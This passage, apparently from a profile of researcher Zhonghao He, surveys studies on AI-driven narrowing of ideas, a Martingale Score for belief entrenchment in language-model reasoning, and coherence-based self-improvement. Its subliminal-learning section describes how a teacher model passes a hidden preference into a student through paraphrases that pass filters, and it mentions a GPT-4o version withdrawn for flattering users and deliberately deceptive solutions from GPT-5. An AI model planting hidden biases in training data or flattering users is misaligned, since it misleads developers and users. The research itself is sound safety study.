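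Evidence against the hypothesis also comes from *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), which reports that seeing AI-generated ideas in an experiment made participants' ideas more diverse as a group, though not individually more creative. The experiment tested how people respond to AI ideas, not the effect of repeatedly training AI on their answers, so it does not refute the hypothesis, but it does show that contact with AI need not reduce diversity.

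Theoretical work supports the idea more strongly. Ghafouri (2025), in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence*, also expects AI to make ideas more uniform at first, but argues that variety can recover if people actively select and recombine what AI gives them. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* (2026) describes how AI platforms connect people who never meet, through the data they share and the predictions they receive. Qiu and colleagues' model has the same structure, with people influencing each other only through the AI. The loop is therefore a plausible mechanism, but nobody has yet shown that it is narrowing people's beliefs.

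### The flow of ideas

Before the ICML conference, He and Qiu had presented a broader argument at a workshop on human-AI alignment. *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes the ways in which AI can influence what individuals and societies know, believe and consider right. He is the first of its seven authors, who include Kleiman-Weiner and Moshe Glickman. The lock-in paper cites Glickman's experiments on how AI amplifies human biases. The workshop accepted *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* as both a poster and a talk. It is probably the paper listed elsewhere in He's CV as "Open Problems in AI Influence".

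Zhonghao He and colleagues distinguish three roles for AI. It produces information, for instance when a chatbot answers a question. It mediates information when it summarises or edits what one person has written for another. It also receives information, as when developers train a model on people's messages. The researchers argue that AI development contains hidden mechanisms of influence, that social dynamics can amplify them, and that early intervention might reverse the dangerous results. Their position paper makes a case for studying these mechanisms but does not measure them.

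The feedback loop in the lock-in paper combines the roles of producer and receiver. The position paper adds mediation, which can affect public opinion even if models never learn from their users. In a 2026 study described by the Oxford Internet Institute, researchers asked language models to improve people's social media posts on contested topics. The edits shifted the positions the posts expressed, and in simulations such shifts could move opinion across a whole network. The direction and size of the effect depended partly on how a platform set up the editing tool.

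## Testing whether models reason towards the truth, and the move to Oxford, 2025–2026

In January 2025, Zhonghao He began a project on what happens to a belief within a single language model as it reasons, whereas the lock-in hypothesis is about beliefs that circulate between people and models. A model that reasons at length might be weighing the arguments or only finding more reasons for its first impression. He lists the work in his 2025 CV under a remote research engineer post at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU).

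The project led to a 2025 paper at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. *Martingale Score* proposes a way to detect biased reasoning without knowing the right answers. Zhonghao He and Tianyi Qiu contributed equally, and Hirokazu Shirado and Maarten Sap of CMU supervised the work.

The bias is belief entrenchment, the tendency of a reasoner to become surer of what it already believed, whatever the evidence. It is hard to recognise in a single case, because someone who thinks an event likely and then becomes surer of it may have found a good argument. But if the starting belief predicts the direction of the change across hundreds of questions, the reasoner is probably biased.

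### The martingale property

A Bayesian reasoner holds beliefs as probabilities and revises them by the rules of probability. Such a reasoner has the martingale property, which means that its expected future belief equals its present belief. Suppose the reasoner gives a hypothesis H the probability P(H) and is about to see some evidence, which could turn out in several ways. After outcome e, it will believe H with probability P(H | e). Its expected future belief is the average of these, weighted by how likely it thinks each outcome is:

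Σ P(e) × P(H | e) = Σ P(H and e) = P(H).

For example, a person awaiting a committee vote on a bill gives the bill a 60% chance of passing. A favourable vote would raise her estimate to 80% and an unfavourable one would lower it to 40%. If she thinks the two results equally likely, her expected future estimate is 60%, the same as now. If she thought a favourable vote more likely, she should have started above 60%.

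A Bayesian reasoner therefore cannot predict which way its belief will change next. If b is the starting belief and Δb is the change, the average of Δb is zero for every value of b.

### The score

He and colleagues test for this by fitting a straight line to a model's beliefs on many questions:

Δb = β₀ + β₁b + error.

The Martingale Score is the estimated slope, β₁. If the average change is zero at every starting belief, the true slope is zero because the change and the starting belief have zero covariance. A positive score means high probabilities tend to rise and low ones tend to fall.

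Suppose a model starts with beliefs of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on four questions, and changes them by −0.06, −0.02, +0.02 and +0.06. The average starting belief is 0.5 and the average change is zero. Multiplying each change by its starting belief's difference from 0.5 and adding the products gives 0.04. The squared differences add up to 0.2, so the slope is 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2. For every extra 0.1 of starting belief, the change is 0.02 higher.

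A score of zero does not prove that a model reasons well. A model that raised every probability by 0.1 would be entirely predictable but would score zero, because the line would be flat. A model that never changed its probabilities would also score zero. He and colleagues open their paper with the example of a stubborn person who refuses to be shown wrong, but the score detects stubbornness only when beliefs become more extreme, so it would miss someone whose beliefs never changed.

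### Results from six models

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4 on three tasks. The models answered forecasting questions from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket, judged contested opinions from r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper, based on its abstract and reviews from OpenReview. They reasoned either step by step ("chain of thought") or by debating with a copy of themselves. Each model was tested with no special instructions, with instructions to think critically, and with instructions to argue only for its existing belief, which gives 18 combinations of model and instructions for each task and way of reasoning. The averages below are simple means of the published scores.

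| Task | Chain of thought: average score | Significantly positive | Debate: average score | Significantly positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 15 of 18 | −0.010 | 0 of 18 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.102 | 18 of 18 | 0.072 | 4 of 18 |
| OpenReview | 0.057 | 15 of 18 | 0.143 | 11 of 18 |

With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. Each score covers a single step of reasoning, and the effects at that scale are small. A score of 0.1 means that a belief starting at 0.8 rises by 0.05 more than one starting at 0.3. The bias may build up over a long chain.

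He and colleagues give a higher chain-of-thought average for OpenReview, 0.086, which matches the average of the scores' absolute values. All three negative scores came from models told to argue only for their existing belief, and one of these scores (−0.149) was the chain-of-thought score furthest from zero. This is a problem for the measure, since those instructions should have produced the most entrenchment.

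Telling models to be critical of their own opinions hardly helped. The average score was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 without it, a difference well within the margin of error. In a combined analysis of all the tasks, He and colleagues found that debate reduced entrenchment. When each task is averaged separately, the reduction appears in forecasting and r/ChangeMyView but not in OpenReview. However, a turn in a debate may not be comparable to a step in a chain of thought.

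DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained mainly by reinforcement learning to reason at length, was significantly less prone to entrenchment than the others. Zhonghao He and colleagues did not study such models systematically, so the results may not apply to most leading models, which now have this kind of training.

The researchers also tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in spring 2025 because it flattered users. It scored 0.070 on r/ChangeMyView, against 0.067 for the version that replaced it. The instructions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the score detects flattery.

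### Does a high score mean worse reasoning?

He and colleagues checked the Martingale Score against accuracy using the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower Brier scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. In forecasting, set-ups with Martingale Scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. With chain of thought, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to one worse than 0.25.

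He and colleagues say they demonstrated that entrenchment causes the loss of accuracy. Their evidence is a correlation across set-ups, with statistical controls for the task, model, instructions and way of reasoning. Something else about a set-up could affect both entrenchment and accuracy. They acknowledge that they did not find the correlation in OpenReview, and suggest that decisions to accept papers are too noisy to serve as a standard of truth.

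The way they measured belief adds another uncertainty. They gave GPT-4o each chain of reasoning and asked it to estimate, as an independent observer, the probability of the answer before the first step and after each one. The estimates therefore measure how the reasoning affects a reader, which matters for users but may differ from the confidence the reasoning model would have reported. This might also explain the strange results in OpenReview, if GPT-4o's starting estimate differed from the belief the model's reasoning then supported. Estimates from three other models and two people correlated well with GPT-4o's (between 0.72 and 0.88), but the two people rated only about 20 problems each.

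A more basic objection is that a poorly calibrated model can score high without being entrenched, if its initial probabilities are too cautious. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to claims that are true 90% of the time, and 0.3 to claims that are true 10% of the time. If it then updates fully on evidence that settles every claim, those that started at 0.7 end at 0.9 on average, a rise of 0.2, and those that started at 0.3 end at 0.1, a fall of 0.2. The slope is 0.4 / 0.4 = 1.0, about four times the highest score in the study.

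This can happen because the martingale property is about the changes a reasoner expects, while the regression uses the changes that actually occur. The two agree only if the reasoner is well calibrated, so that events it considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Overconfidence has the opposite effect. A model that gave 0.9 to claims true 70% of the time and 0.1 to claims true 30% of the time would score −0.5 when it learned the truth, which could hide real entrenchment.

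He and colleagues don't discuss this case. They mention that language models are often poorly calibrated, but only to explain why they have a judge estimate the beliefs. They also report that reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average, as one would expect if some of the models' first estimates were too cautious. The forecasting results are the best evidence against this explanation. If high scores came mainly from cautious models learning the truth, the high-scoring models should have been more accurate, but they were less accurate. r/ChangeMyView had the highest chain-of-thought scores but has no correct answers to compare with, so excessive caution remains a possible explanation there.

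He and colleagues suggest using the score as a training objective. Training on the score alone would be risky, because a model could reach zero by never revising its predictions. They propose checking whether such training also improves Brier scores, which would reveal this failure.

### Preferences that survive paraphrasing

A model can also pick up a leaning during training from seemingly unrelated text. In an earlier experiment, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After training on those numbers, a "student" copy of the same model named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before. The researchers called this subliminal learning.

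*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tested whether this also happens with ordinary sentences whose meaning is fixed. Isaia Gisler of ETH Zürich did the study, jointly supervised by He and Qiu. The researchers told a teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. Another model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 or contained words linked to the animal. They then trained a student model on 10,000 of the remaining examples and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each. For comparison, they trained another student on paraphrases from a teacher with no favourite.

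The student of the dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the comparison student did, and the student of the eagle-loving teacher chose eagles 11.1 points more often. The differences for elephants (2.6 points) and wolves (2.1 points) were small but significant, while the 3.6-point difference for owls was not significant.

In the next experiment, the sentences disparaged the animal, for instance by calling dolphins vicious bullies. The teacher's preference still transferred almost unchanged, with a rise of 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. Frequent mention of the animals wasn't enough to cause this, because the neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same sentences had no significant effect. A second check and manual inspection also found that the teachers had softened or reversed the insults in only 0.3% of the accepted dolphin paraphrases and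 0.1% of the eagle ones.

AI companies that train models on text written by other models may therefore be unable to find a bias in that text just by reading it. Gisler and colleagues suggest keeping records of which model produced the data and testing that model directly. They tested only one model and only animal preferences, and people did not systematically check the paraphrases. Their margins of error reflect differences between the 50 questions, not between repeated training runs.

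Other researchers soon found the effect in another model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) transmitted a preference for tigers through paraphrases in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Following a similar study by another group, they used different sentences from those Gisler and colleagues used, so the result does not depend on one dataset or one company's model. Neel Nanda, a co-author, had commented on Zhonghao He's interpretability proposal in 2023.

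Blank and colleagues also offer an explanation for how a preference passes from teacher to student. Telling the teacher model that it loves tigers shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, known as a steering vector. The shift slightly changes everything the teacher writes, and a student trained on that writing learns a similar shift. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher, the preference largely failed to pass on. This may be why preferences for some animals pass on more readily than others. In a test of 16 animals using number sequences, a steering vector could not induce a preference for four of them, and none of those four preferences passed to the student.

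They found the effect only when they trained a small set of added weights. When they retrained all the weights of the three models they compared, the student did not acquire the preference. The danger may therefore be smaller for companies that retrain whole models.

### Coherence as a guide to truth

Training a model on its own output can also make it more accurate, even if nobody tells it which answers are right. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. Zhonghao He is the third of the four authors.

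Their explanation is that these methods look for a set of answers that fit together well. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the whole set. For answers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, this is

log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

In one of their examples, a model answers questions about which sauces go with burgers and fries. It gives a probability of 0.3 to mayonnaise on both, and 0.175 to mustard on the burger with ketchup on the fries. Mayonnaise on both is more coherent, scoring −1.74 against −2.51 for the other pair. When the model considers each food separately, mustard on the burger and ketchup on the fries are each more likely than mayonnaise (0.35 against 0.3). Choosing the most likely answer to each question separately therefore does not give the most coherent set.

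With many questions, there are too many combinations of answers to check, so Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method. It repeatedly picks a question and draws a new answer based on the current answers to all the others. Over many rounds, the answers tend to become more coherent.

Debate between two copies of a model follows the same procedure with only two "questions", the case for a claim and the case against it. Each side repeatedly rewrites its argument in response to the other's current one. Qiu and colleagues therefore call debate an exact case of the theory, while other methods of self-improvement fit it only approximately. This match follows almost directly from how they define debate, and it concerns only the procedure, so it does not show that the side with the better case wins.

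The theory predicts that the method will succeed when the original model is a good guide to the truth, so that it rates true answers as fitting together better than false ones. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among a family of related methods, using the model closest to the real distribution of answers gives the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy. They point out that this does not make it the best method in practice, and they did not compare it with rivals. They expect the method to fail when the questions concern a niche that the training data barely covered, or when the process runs too long and the answers become unnatural.

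Their experiments fit these predictions but are preliminary. A small Llama model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. Runs peaked at 45.9% on average, about halfway through, so stopping earlier would have given better results. But finding the best round requires knowing some of the correct answers. On problems not used in the process, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%.

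In another test, a very small model compared honest solutions to hard mathematics problems with ones that GPT-5 had deliberately made wrong but convincing. When the model judged them one by one, the deceptive solutions seemed more probable, but the honest ones scored higher on a measure of how well related solutions fitted together. It is unknown whether this method would work on deception that nobody had asked for.

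A conspiracy theory can also be coherent. Qiu and colleagues respond to this objection that such a theory would conflict with the many facts a model has learned from its training data, though they leave open whether this is always enough to single out the truth. Their response is weakest where the data contains a widespread error, which is the situation the lock-in hypothesis describes.

The method also illustrates the calibration problem with the Martingale Score. Looking for the most probable set of answers tends to turn mild leanings into firm conclusions, which would probably produce a high score. But the model became more accurate on the mathematics problems.

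### Mentoring, grants and the post at Oxford

In June 2025, Zhonghao He began another remote project with Andreea Bobu of MIT, on using reinforcement learning to infer what people want and how much they understand. From July 2025, he also co-mentored two projects at Algoverse, a remote research programme, whose subjects included training models with the Martingale Score. On his website, He says he was also a mentor at the Supervised Program for Alignment Research.

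The Martingale Score paper acknowledges financial support from the Foresight Institute, Lambda, Open Philanthropy and the Cosmos Institute. The Cosmos Institute grant was for a project called "Martingale Training", and grant winners had 90 days to build a prototype.

The subliminal learning paper of March 2026 still lists him at Cambridge, months after the end date he gives for his degree. The coherence paper lists him at Oxford. By August 2026, he was a research associate at Oxford's Laboratory for Human-Centered AI, according to HAI Lab. The philosopher Philipp Koralus founded the laboratory in 2024 to bring philosophers and programmers together. Zhonghao He and colleagues had already cited Koralus's work on truth-seeking AI in the Martingale Score paper.

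The terms of the post are less clear. In the coherence paper, Qiu and Zhonghao He describe themselves as "CI research fellows" affiliated with the laboratory. "CI" probably stands for the Cosmos Institute, which works closely with the laboratory and typically pays its fellows $75,000 a year. However, in June 2026 the institute's *Research & Fellowships* page listed Qiu but not He as a current fellow, and the laboratory's page gives only Qiu the title of Cosmos Fellow. No public record gives Zhonghao He's start date.

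At Oxford, he is working on how to align AI with people's preferences when those preferences keep changing, partly because of AI itself. He hopes to use reflective equilibrium as the target. This is an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, in which people adjust their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two agree. The laboratory's page describes him as an incoming doctoral student in computer science at Johns Hopkins University.
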